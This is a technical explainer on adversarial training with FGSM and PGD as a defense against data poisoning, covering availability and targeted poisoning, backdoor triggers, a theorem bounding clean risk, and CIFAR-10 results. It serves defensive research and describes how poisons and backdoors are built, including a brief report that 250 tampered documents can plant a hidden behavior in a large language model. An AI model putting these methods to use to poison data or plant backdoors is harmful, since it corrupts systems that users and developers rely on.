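# Adversarial training with FGSM and PGD as a defense against data poisoning

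## Data poisoning, FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs altered to raise the model's own error. Researchers developed it in the 2010s to protect image classifiers from pictures that an attacker has changed very slightly to fool them. In data poisoning, a different threat, the attacker tampers with the model's training data. Nearly all machine learning assumes that training data resemble the data a model will process in use, and the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) treats poisoning as an attack on that assumption. Anand (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 tampered documents are enough to plant a hidden behavior in a large language model. Some researchers now recommend adversarial training against poisoning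 as well.

### Poisoning and evasion

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm changes these parameters a little at a time until the function assigns the right labels to the training images. The parameters then stay fixed while the model labels new images. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters one of these new images and leaves the model unchanged. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker alters training images or their labels, or adds new examples to the training set. This corrupts the parameters, which can change how the model labels images that nobody has altered.

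In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam emails that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages.

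The spam attack is a case of availability poisoning, which aims to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs until the model is useless. Suppose a company collects animal photographs from the web, and an attacker has changed the pixels of every photograph by an amount too small to notice but left the labels correct. A model trained on these photographs may learn the added pattern instead of the animals, and then do badly on ordinary photographs that lack it. Tao, Feng and colleagues call such slight changes to correctly labeled examples delusive attacks. The owner of the photographs can use the same technique to stop others from training on them, and researchers call the result unlearnable examples.

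Targeted poisoning has a narrower aim. The attacker wants the trained model to mislabel one particular photograph, such as labeling a certain dog a frog. The attacker slightly alters a few frog pictures in the training set so that the model learns to represent them much as it represents the chosen dog. At test time, the model labels the unmodified dog photograph a frog but still labels other dogs correctly. NIST notes that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. A single wrong label does not, which is one reason targeted poisoning is hard to catch.

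A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the attack that introduced the idea in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. If the patch is a white square in the corner and the target class is "cat", the trained model labels a dog or a truck as a cat whenever the square is there, and behaves normally when it isn't. Later attacks used physical objects as triggers, such as sunglasses and earrings worn in front of a face-recognition system. A backdoor attacker has to control both the training data and the test image, and NIST knows of no other attack that requires this.

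The BadNets poisons are dirty-label, meaning that their labels are wrong. A picture of a dog carries the label "cat", for example, and a person looking through the data could spot it. Clean-label poisons keep their correct labels, which matters because attackers often can't choose the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a service that collects suspected malware, for instance, but antivirus tools then label it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones. The altered animal photographs and altered frogs above are also clean-label, so checking the labels would not expose either set.

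### Gradients and perturbation budgets

Both the attacks and the defense use the gradient of the loss. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the output of a model with parameters θ is for an image x with correct label y. Ordinary training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed, which gives one number for every pixel value in the image. The loss would increase if a pixel value with a positive number were made slightly brighter, or if one with a negative number were made slightly darker.

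The definition of an adversarial example includes a limit on how much the attacker can change the original image, called the perturbation budget ε. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a dog with a cat without using gradients, but the correct label would change too. The usual measure of the change is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. All the images within ε of an original make up its L-infinity ball, which is shaped like a box because each value can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others.

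Digital images usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software often rescales this range to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255, which some papers write as ε = 8, lets each value change by at most eight levels, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three color channels, for a total of 3,072 values, all of which can change at once.

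Other norms measure the change differently. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L0 norm is the number of entries that changed. The defender's choice of norm matters greatly for poisoning. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels gives an L2 length of about 1.7 and stays within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Adding a white square of three by three pixels to a black background changes only 27 values, under 1% of the image, but it changes each by the full 255 levels. That change is tiny under the L0 norm but more than thirty times too large for the L-infinity budget.

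The attacker and the defender each choose a perturbation budget, which limits how much an image can be changed. The attacker picks one small enough for the changes to go unnoticed. The defender picks one for adversarial training, usually without knowing the attacker's, so the two may differ.

### FGSM: one step

Christian Szegedy and others had shown by 2014 that small changes could make neural networks misclassify images, but they found those changes with an optimization method too slow to run throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied a fast alternative, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

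```
x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))
```

FGSM computes the model's loss on the image, then uses backpropagation to get the gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓ L. It keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, multiplies the signs by ε, and adds the result to the image. Every value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by exactly the full budget in the direction that seems to raise the loss. In practice, one then clips the result to the range of valid pixel values.

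A classifier with three weights shows why this works so well. Let the score be the weighted sum of three inputs with the weights w = (2, −3, 1), and let a positive score mean "dog". For the input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) the score is

```
2·0.5 − 3·0.2 + 1·0.1 = 0.5
```

and the model correctly answers "dog". Raising the loss means lowering the score, so the attacker should reduce every input with a positive weight and increase every input with a negative one. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the input to (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), and the new score is

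```
2·0.4 − 3·0.3 + 1·0.0 = −0.1
```

The model's answer has flipped. The score fell by 0.1 · (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No change within the budget could have lowered it further, because each input has already moved as far as allowed in the harmful direction. FGSM therefore finds the worst perturbation within the budget for any linear model.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this arithmetic. If a model has n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, a budget of ε per input can shift the score by ε·m·n, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs even though the budget stays fixed. With the average weight of 2 from the example and 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 can move the score by about 193. Changes too small to see individually add up because they all push the score in the same direction, whereas random noise of the same size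 mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are linear enough for the same thing to happen, and their tests support this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an FGSM budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 caused one neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

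### PGD: several steps

FGSM uses the gradient at the starting point for the entire distance, which is safe if the loss is linear but not if it curves. Suppose an input has a budget of 1 and the loss after a change of d is 2 + 0.6d − d². At d = 0 the loss is 2 and the slope is positive, so FGSM moves all the way to d = 1. But the loss peaks at d = 0.3 and falls to 1.6 by d = 1, so the supposed adversarial example is easier for the model than the original input. An attacker who moves by 0.25 and then recomputes the slope reaches a loss of 2.09 after one step, slightly overshoots the peak on the next, and then turns back.

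Projected gradient descent, or PGD, turns that caution into a method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for both attack and defense. Each step follows the rule

```
x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )
```

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. Π is projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. With an L-infinity budget, projection is clipping. If a value began at 120 and the budget is eight levels, a step from 127 to 129 is clipped to 128. Mądry and colleagues also start each search at a random point in the ball instead of at the original image. For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of two levels each and a budget of eight. Seven such steps could cover 14 levels, so a search that starts near the middle of the ball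 can reach the edge and keep adjusting along it.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for several images and compared the final losses. The searches ended at clearly different points but reached nearly the same losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The experiments make the conjecture plausible, but they cannot rule out an isolated, much higher peak that gradient methods rarely find.

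### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem with two opposed parts:

```
min over θ of   E over (x, y) of  [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

S is the set of allowed changes, for instance every δ with no entry larger than ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss the most for a given image and the current parameters. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data (E denotes the average). FGSM and PGD are two ways of approximating the inner maximum. A model that achieves a very small value on the whole problem resists every attack in S, but it may not resist changes outside S.

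In practice the trainer alternates between the two parts. With PGD as the attack, the loop looks like this:

```
choose a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K
start with random parameters θ

for each pass through the training data:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:

        x_adv = x + random noise between −ε and +ε
        repeat K times:
            g     = gradient of L(θ, x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
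            x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
            clip x_adv to within ε of x, and to valid pixel values

        update θ to lower L(θ, x_adv, y)
```

With K set to 1, α set to ε and no random start, this becomes training with FGSM. The attack runs inside the loop because each update changes θ, and an example misclassified under the old parameters may be classified correctly under the new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, writing that they "continually update our supply of adversarial examples" to suit the current model. The method is slow because each of the K steps needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

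Adversarial training updates the parameters using the gradient of the loss on attacked images, but the worst-case image changes whenever the parameters do. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient computed at the worst-case input still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the usual neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on observation instead, and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

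In the 2014 version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart, whereas the min-max formula uses only the attacked image. Their method cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they added random noise of the same size to the training images instead, the error was 86.2%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the changes. Their method also made the model slightly more accurate on ordinary digits.

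The trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness looks worse with harder images and stronger attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, while a network of the same design reached 95.2% with standard training. The PGD-trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget learned to handle those examples but gained no resistance to PGD.

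In the same experiments, the protection depended closely on the training budget. The MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.3 resisted attacks of that size or smaller, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker's budget slightly exceeded 0.3.

### From altered inputs to corrupted training data

All of these results concern evasion and assume that the defender can trust the training data. The loop above doesn't check where x and y came from. If an attacker has labeled a dog as a cat, the loop finds the hardest nearby version of that dog image and trains the model to classify it as a cat. If the attacker has shifted the pixels, the loop centers its ball on the shifted image. Using adversarial training against poisoning therefore needs support beyond its success against evasion.

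*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) argues that each earlier defense against poisoning fails easily against adaptive attacks, reduces test accuracy too much, or doesn't generalize to other kinds of poisoning. It cites adversarial training's strong record against evasion attacks and extends the method to poisoning and backdoor attacks. Tao and colleagues call adversarial training "a principled defense" against slight changes to correctly labeled training data, based on a mathematical guarantee.

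eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a chapter in a 2025 open textbook, advises changing the training process to reduce the influence of poisoned examples. It recommends "gradient-based techniques" against backdoors and targeted poisoning without naming one. NIST counts adversarial training among the three classes of defense that have remained effective against evasion, but warns that generating the adversarial examples during training takes a lot of computation. For availability poisoning, NIST lists different robust training methods: ensembles of models that vote, loss functions that exclude the worst-fitting examples, and random noise added during training.

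The practical recommendation is to train on FGSM or PGD examples whenever the training data may be corrupted. This protects mainly against the kinds of pattern used in training, and it requires a lot of computation because the trainer must keep regenerating the examples as the model changes.

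## The theory: what adversarial training can guarantee on poisoned data

The mathematical case for using adversarial training against poisoning rests on one short theorem. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved that if an attacker moves each training input only slightly and leaves the labels alone, a model's average loss on the original data cannot exceed its adversarial loss on the poisoned data. The defender never sees the original data, but can estimate the adversarial loss on the poisoned data and train to lower it. The theorem is useful against availability poisoning, but not against targeted poisoning or backdoors. The separate argument that adversarial training protects against backdoors is informal and doesn't cover some common triggers.

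### The theorem and its proof

The natural risk is a model's average loss on ordinary inputs. The adversarial risk is the average of the highest loss within ε of each input, which is what the min-max formula from the previous section minimizes. If no training input has moved by more than ε and every label is intact, then

```
natural risk on the original data  ≤  adversarial risk on the poisoned data
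```

This holds for every classifier and every data distribution. It also holds for any measure of distance, as long as the attacker and the defender use the same one.

If x is the original dog photograph and p is the attacker's change, the training set contains x + p. Adversarial training looks for the highest loss among all images within ε of x + p. The original photograph is one of those images because p is no larger than ε. For example, if the attacker raised a pixel value from 120 to 127, a defender with a budget of eight levels considers every value from 119 to 135, which includes 120. The highest loss among these images is therefore at least as high as the loss on the original photograph, and averaging over all photographs gives the theorem. The defender doesn't need to know what p was or which photographs the attacker changed.

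Tao and colleagues state the result for whole distributions of data, using the ∞-Wasserstein distance. A distribution is like sand spread over the space of possible images, piled higher where images are more common. Pydi and Jog (2022) explain in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that two distributions are within ε of each other if one can rearrange the first into the second without moving any sand farther than ε. The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around a distribution contains every distribution reachable in this way. Other Wasserstein distances average how far the sand moves, so a little may move far if the rest stays put, whereas the ∞ version counts only the longest move. Tao and colleagues also treat images with different labels as infinitely far apart, so no sand can move from "dog" to "cat".

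The proof uses the symmetry of distance. If the poisoned distribution lies within ε of the original, the original lies within ε of the poisoned one. The model's loss on the worst distribution in the ball around the poisoned data must therefore be at least as high as its loss on the original. An earlier result shows that this worst-case loss equals the model's adversarial risk on the poisoned data, so that risk is an upper bound on the loss on the original data. This version treats the training set as unordered. If a model learns from its examples as a sequence, an attacker might exploit the order, and Tao and colleagues leave that case open.

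### Robust and non-robust features

The theorem doesn't explain why such small changes do so much damage. To explain this, Tao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature, where a feature is any pattern in the input that helps predict the label. A robust feature, which might be the overall shape of a dog, stays predictive after any change within the budget. A non-robust feature is predictive on ordinary data, but a change within the budget can cancel or reverse it. An example is a faint pixel pattern that is slightly more common in dog photographs. Standard training uses both kinds because both lower the loss.

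They work this out in a model with two classes, +1 and −1, and Gaussian noise:

```
strong feature:        x₁ = y + noise
10,000 weak features:  xᵢ = 0.01·y + noise
```

Here y is the label, and the noise is independent for each feature, with a variance of 1. The strong feature alone predicts the label correctly 84.1% of the time. A single weak feature predicts it correctly only 50.4% of the time, but there are 10,000 of them.

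The best classifier weights each feature by its mean, so its score is x₁ plus 0.01 times the sum of the weak features. For an example of class +1, the strong feature contributes 1 to the average score and the weak features together contribute 10,000 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 1, for a total of 2. The variance is also 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.41. The classifier errs only when noise lowers the score by more than 2, which is 1.41 standard deviations, so it is right 92.1% of the time.

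An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can shift every weak feature against the label, so that its mean for class +1 falls from 0.01 to −0.01. Each shift is a fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation and would be very hard to notice in any one example. Standard training on this data learns to subtract the weak features instead of adding them. The resulting classifier is still 92.1% accurate on the poisoned data, so an ordinary check on held-out poisoned examples would not reveal the problem. On clean data, the weak features now contribute −1 to the average score and cancel the strong feature exactly, so accuracy drops to 50%. With 40,000 weak features, it would drop to about 9%.

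Adversarial training with the same budget of 0.02 avoids this. If the model gives a weak feature a negative weight, which fits the poisoned data, the inner attack can raise that feature from −0.01 to +0.01 for class +1, so the weight counts against the correct class. A positive weight does more harm, because the attack can lower the feature to −0.03. The best weight is therefore zero. The attack only lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.98, so the best linear classifier under attack uses that feature alone and is 84.1% accurate on clean data.

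If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, risk is the error rate, and the theorem can be checked on these numbers. The adversarially trained classifier has an error of 15.9% on clean data and an adversarial error of 16.4% on the poisoned data. For the classifier from standard training, the figures are 50.0% and 50.6%. Its ordinary error on the poisoned data is only 7.9%, so in this case the defender would see a warning sign in the adversarial error but not in the ordinary error.

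The attacker can instead strengthen the weak features, raising their mean from 0.01 to 0.03. These features still point to the correct class, but standard training gives them three times their proper weight. The classifier picks up too much of their noise and is 89.7% accurate on clean data. Adversarial training helps because the inner attack lowers every feature's mean by 0.02, leaving means of 0.98 and 0.01, almost the original values. The classifier therefore gives the weak features about their proper weight and recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy.

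| Training data | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (budget 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Weak features reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Weak features strengthened | 89.7% | 92.1% |

Tao and colleagues prove the general pattern for this family of distributions. Reversing the weak features always does more harm than strengthening them, and in both cases the best robust linear classifier is more accurate than the one from standard training. With about 1,100 weak features, strengthening them lowers accuracy below that of the strong feature alone, but the harm shrinks as their number becomes very large. The first row of the table shows that without an attack, adversarial training lowers accuracy by eight points because it discards weak features that help predict the label.

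The guarantee covers only clean test inputs. In the last row, the adversarially trained classifier relies on the weak features about as much as the best standard classifier does, so an evasion attack with a budget of 0.02 would cut its accuracy to about 49%. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that doubling the defender's budget is always enough to cover both threats, because one ε undoes the poisoning, as before, and the other covers the change at test time. In the two-Gaussian model, a budget of 0.03 would already be enough.

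### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem requires a defender's budget at least as large as the attacker's. With a smaller budget, the original photograph may lie outside the ball, and the inequality can fail. In the two-Gaussian model with reversed features, a defender's budget of 0.005 still leaves the weak features with negative weights, and clean accuracy only recovers to about 67%. But a budget of 0.01 removes the weak features entirely, even though the attacker used twice that, so the condition is sufficient but not always necessary. A very large budget makes the bound loose and starts to remove useful features. In this model, a budget of 1 would remove the strong feature too.

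If risk means the error rate, a few inputs beyond the budget do limited harm. Suppose a fraction q of the inputs moved farther than the budget ε. Even if the model gets them all wrong, its clean error is at most its adversarial error plus q. If the defender knows only the average distance moved, q is at most that average divided by ε. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of this kind for data that change between training and use. The bound weakens quickly as the average distance grows. With a budget of eight levels and an average shift of two, it adds 25 percentage points to the possible error.

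Wrong labels break the argument in a different way. If an attacker labels a dog photograph "cat", the correctly labeled original is not in the defender's ball, however large the budget. The error-rate version again tolerates a few exceptions, and mislabeling 1% of the data adds one percentage point to the bound. But the usual training losses have no upper limit, so even a few wrong labels can void their bound. Other methods have guarantees for this kind of corruption, but for simpler models. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) estimate the worst-case loss when an attacker has corrupted a fraction of the training data, with an error that grows at most with the square root of that fraction. Their proof covers generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, but not neural networks.

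The theorem also relies on the highest loss in the ball, which FGSM and PGD search for but may not find. In the curved-loss example from the previous section, FGSM stopped at a loss of 1.6 while the peak was 2.09. If the original image were at that peak, its loss would exceed the adversarial loss that the defender measured, so the measured loss would not be an upper bound. The bound still holds if the search finds a loss at least as high as the original image's, but the defender can't check this without the original. Tao and colleagues suggest replacing PGD with certified training, which computes a proven upper limit on the loss in the ball.

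In their follow-up, Tao and colleagues trained a network on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images using PGD with a budget of 8/255, then attacked it at test time with the same budget. The error was 43.4% under FGSM, 49.4% under a 20-step PGD attack, and 53.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. The true adversarial error is at least 53.0%, so FGSM understated it by at least 9.6 points and PGD by at least 3.6.

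The same network had an error of only 17.8% on ordinary images. Here the theorem would guarantee an error no higher than some figure above 53%, a bound that is true but too loose to ensure good accuracy.

 

The bound is useful only when the adversarial risk is small, which it rarely is on difficult images. Lowering the bound also doesn't guarantee that the quantity it limits will fall, though in practice it usually does. In Tao and colleagues' own experiments, adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy that their attacks had removed. But an attacker who stays within the budget can try to raise the adversarial risk, and the theorem doesn't rule out success. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports strong poisoning effects even under adversarial training.

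The theorem relates two risks on full distributions, so a low adversarial loss on the training images alone doesn't establish the bound. A network can reach a low adversarial loss on its training images and a much higher one on new images, a problem known as robust overfitting. Tao and colleagues list the lack of a generalization analysis as a limitation. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this gap. It allows for sampling error by enlarging the set of distributions that the model must handle. With high probability, the training loss then limits the adversarial loss on new data.

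### Why targeted poisons and backdoors fall outside

The theorem limits an average over clean inputs, and neither targeted poisoning nor a backdoor needs to change that average much. For example, the altered frog pictures that make a model label one particular dog a frog can satisfy every premise of the theorem, with small changes and correct labels. On a test set of 10,000 images, even a 1% bound on the error rate would still allow a hundred mistakes, and the attacker needs only one. The image-by-image argument doesn't rule out this attack either, because it protects the original versions of the training images and the chosen dog is not one of them.

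Backdoor attackers aim to preserve accuracy on clean inputs, and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) includes this in its definition: training on the backdoored data should not significantly change performance on clean inputs. A model can therefore satisfy the theorem's inequality by a wide margin and still classify every image containing the trigger as a cat. The theorem does not bound the loss on those images because they don't belong to the original distribution.

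### The informal argument for backdoors

People who expect adversarial training to stop backdoors usually rely on a different argument, which *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes. The argument is that an adversarially trained model keeps its prediction when the input changes within the allowed range, and adding a trigger changes the input. If the model predicts "dog" everywhere in the ball around a dog photograph, it also predicts "dog" for the photograph with the trigger, as long as that version lies inside the ball.

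Something similar should happen during training. In a clean-label attack, some cat photographs carry the trigger. If the trigger fits within the budget, the inner search can remove it, so the model has to learn to recognize those cats without it. In a dirty-label attack, a dog photograph with the trigger is labeled "cat", and the ball around it includes the same dog without the trigger. Adversarial training pushes the model to predict "cat" throughout that ball, while the many unpoisoned dog photographs push it to predict "dog" on similar images. The unpoisoned photographs will probably have more influence because there are more of them, but this is not guaranteed.

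The argument also assumes that the model gives the same answer everywhere within the ball. The CIFAR-10 network above did not, because AutoAttack changed its answer from right to wrong on about 35% of test images. A backdoor attacker can look for triggers that exploit such failures. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), the trigger is a type of adversarial perturbation, and adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success rate even though it made the model more accurate under PGD.

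Many triggers don't fit inside the ball. A patch trigger replaces the pixels beneath it, whereas a blended trigger mixes a pattern into the whole image. Gao and colleagues write a blended image as (1 − α)·x + α·t, where t is the pattern and α sets how visible it is. The table shows what happens to a color value of 120 when the defender's budget is eight levels.

| Trigger | New value | Change in levels | Within the budget? |
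|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque white patch | 255 | 135 | No |
| Opaque black patch | 0 | 120 | No |
| White pattern blended at α = 0.10 | 133.5 | 13.5 | No |
| White pattern blended at α = 0.05 | 126.75 | 6.75 | Yes |

Gao and colleagues use a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard as one of their triggers. Placing it on a patch of uniform color turns some pixels black and others white. Whatever the starting value, some pixels change by at least 128 levels, which is 16 times the budget.

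Raising the budget to 128 levels doesn't solve the problem. Every color value from 0 to 255 is within 128 levels of 128, so a plain gray image would lie inside the ball around every photograph. The model can give that gray image only one label. With ten equally common classes, that label would be wrong for nine photographs out of ten, so adversarial accuracy could not exceed 10%. If L-infinity training with a usable budget does weaken a patch backdoor, it must do so for some other reason.

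## Experiments with slight perturbations across the training set

According to the theorem, adversarial training should work when an attacker has changed the training images slightly and left the labels correct. Experiments on small photographs support this. When every CIFAR-10 training image is perturbed by up to 8/255, standard training often does no better than guessing, while PGD training reaches a clean accuracy of about 85%. But PGD training does no better when the training images are unperturbed, whereas standard training then reaches about 95%. Other defenses have since matched or surpassed PGD training.

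### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues built five attacks, P1 to P5. For the first four, they trained an ordinary network on the original images and used its gradients to choose the perturbations.

P1 gives each class a fixed wrong partner. If the partner of "dog" is "cat", P1 changes every dog photograph until the network classifies it as a cat, but keeps the label "dog". A new model trained on these images learns to treat faint cat patterns as a sign of a dog, and then classifies real cats as dogs. P2 makes each dog photograph even easier to recognize as a dog. The new model relies on the added pattern and does worse on ordinary photographs, where the pattern is much weaker. P3 and P4 are versions of P1 and P2 in which all images of a class share one perturbation. P5 adds one random pattern per class to every image of that class, which requires no network.

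The sixth attack, L2C (2019), trains a second network to produce the perturbations that make a newly trained classifier least accurate on clean data. This took more than five days of computation, compared with 39 minutes for P1 and about six seconds for P5.

Tao and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18, an image classifier, on each poisoned training set. Their PGD training used seven steps and the same perturbation limit as the poisons, 8/255. For comparison, they also trained on images with random noise of the same size. The table gives clean accuracies, each from a single training run.

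| Training data | Standard training | Training with random noise | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| L2C | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
| P1 | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| P2 | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| P3 | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| P4 | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| P5 | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Random noise barely helps, except for a modest gain against P5, so the direction of the defender's perturbations matters here, as it did against evasion. PGD training stays between 82.8% and 86.7% in every row, and the differences between rows can't be interpreted from single runs. P1 does far more damage than P2, which fits the two-Gaussian model, where reversing the weak features hurt more than strengthening them.

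On unpoisoned data (first row), PGD training makes nearly three times as many mistakes as standard training. Some variants lose less accuracy, such as one that stops the search for each image soon after the model misclassifies it, which reached 87.4%. Averaged over the six attacks, accuracy is 21% with standard training and 85% with PGD training. On these figures, a defender who wants the highest expected accuracy should choose PGD training only if the chance of such an attack is above about 13%.

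The same pattern held for several other network designs and for a two-class subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It also held for models that learn without human labels by predicting how far each image has been rotated.

None of the six attacks takes adversarial training into account. P1 to P4 use the gradients of a network with standard training, and L2C optimizes against one. The experiment therefore shows that PGD training can undo perturbations of this kind within its budget, but it leaves open whether other perturbations within that budget would survive, because nobody had searched for one. Tao and colleagues later found slight changes to training data that stop adversarial training with a conventional budget from producing a model that resists evasion.

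### Adversarial examples as poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) arrived at the idea behind P1 independently in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They ran 250 steps of PGD against a network trained on clean images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and kept the original labels. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images classified only 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison reduced accuracy to 19.9%.

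The model trained on the poisoned images fitted 99.99% of them but classified only 6.2% of the originals correctly. This is worse than guessing, so the model must have learned something systematically wrong. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed each class toward a fixed partner class, the new model confused exactly those pairs on clean images. When they relabeled the poisoned images with the classes predicted by the network used to craft the perturbations, accuracy rose to 75.7%. The perturbations evidently contain useful features of the wrong class.

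For the poisoned model, then, the original photographs are themselves adversarial examples, which is why PGD training helps.

Fowl and colleagues tried seven defenses against the version with partner classes and averaged five runs for each. Adversarial training reached 83.0%. The next best defense, a privacy technique that clips the training gradients and adds noise to them, reached 24.6%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 15.9%, and blurring reached 11.9%. Random noise and two methods that cut out or swap patches stayed near or below 10%.

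Adversarial training reduces accuracy more on harder datasets, even without poisoning. On the full ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Fowl and colleagues cite a drop in a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% with standard training to 47.91% with adversarial training. They don't give the perturbation budget for the second model, and a smaller one would probably reduce accuracy less. Still, the 28-point drop is about three times the loss on CIFAR-10.

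These attacks also need control of almost the whole training set. When a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images were clean and the rest poisoned, standard training reached 88.2% accuracy, which is higher than PGD training reaches even on fully clean data. A company that perturbs every photograph it publishes can have that control, unless whoever trains the model already has older copies. An attacker who adds some images to a large web collection usually can't, and adversarial training would then probably reduce accuracy more than the attack would.

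### When the budgets don't match

The theorem requires a defender's budget at least as large as the attacker's, but against fixed attacks a smaller one is often enough. Tao and colleagues varied the defender's budget against poisons with an L2 length of 0.5. The best budget was about 0.4 for P3 and P4, about 0.25 for P1 and P2, and only about 0.1 for P5. Larger budgets reduced accuracy slightly, and budgets well below these values left much of the damage.

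Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, tested a pattern generated by an autoregressive process, which computes each new value from the values before it and uses neither a network nor the data. The process starts with random noise along two edges of the image and slides a three-by-three window across the rest, setting each new value to a weighted sum of the other eight in the window. Each class has its own weights. The finished pattern is scaled to an L2 length of 1. It looks complicated to a person but is very simple for a network, because one small filter per set of weights can recognize it. The researchers wrote a three-layer network by hand that sorts the patterns perfectly.

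A network can easily use such a pattern to lower its training loss without learning what the photographs show. With standard training, the pattern cut the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 93.6% to 11.8%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then trained with PGD at four L2 budgets. They compared their pattern with perturbations that raise the loss, as Fowl and colleagues' do, and with perturbations that lower it, as P2 does. All the poisons had a length of 1.

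| Defender's L2 budget | Unpoisoned | Autoregressive | Loss-raising | Loss-lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 87.1% | 33.2% | 33.3% | 70.7% |
| 0.25 | 84.8% | 57.1% | 72.3% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| 0.75 | 77.0% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 79.1% |

Adversarial training with half the attacker's budget is enough to neutralize all three poisons. A quarter is enough for the loss-lowering poison, but the autoregressive one still lowers accuracy by about 28 points, roughly a third of the drop under standard training. The results for poisoned data are averages of three runs, which varied by up to about four points at the larger budgets, so the cases where poisoned data seem to give higher accuracy than clean data may be due to chance.

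Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with L-infinity budgets. Their poisons had a budget of 8/255, except for the autoregressive pattern, which normally has an L2 limit. The attack in the last row treats the attacker and the trainer as players in a game.

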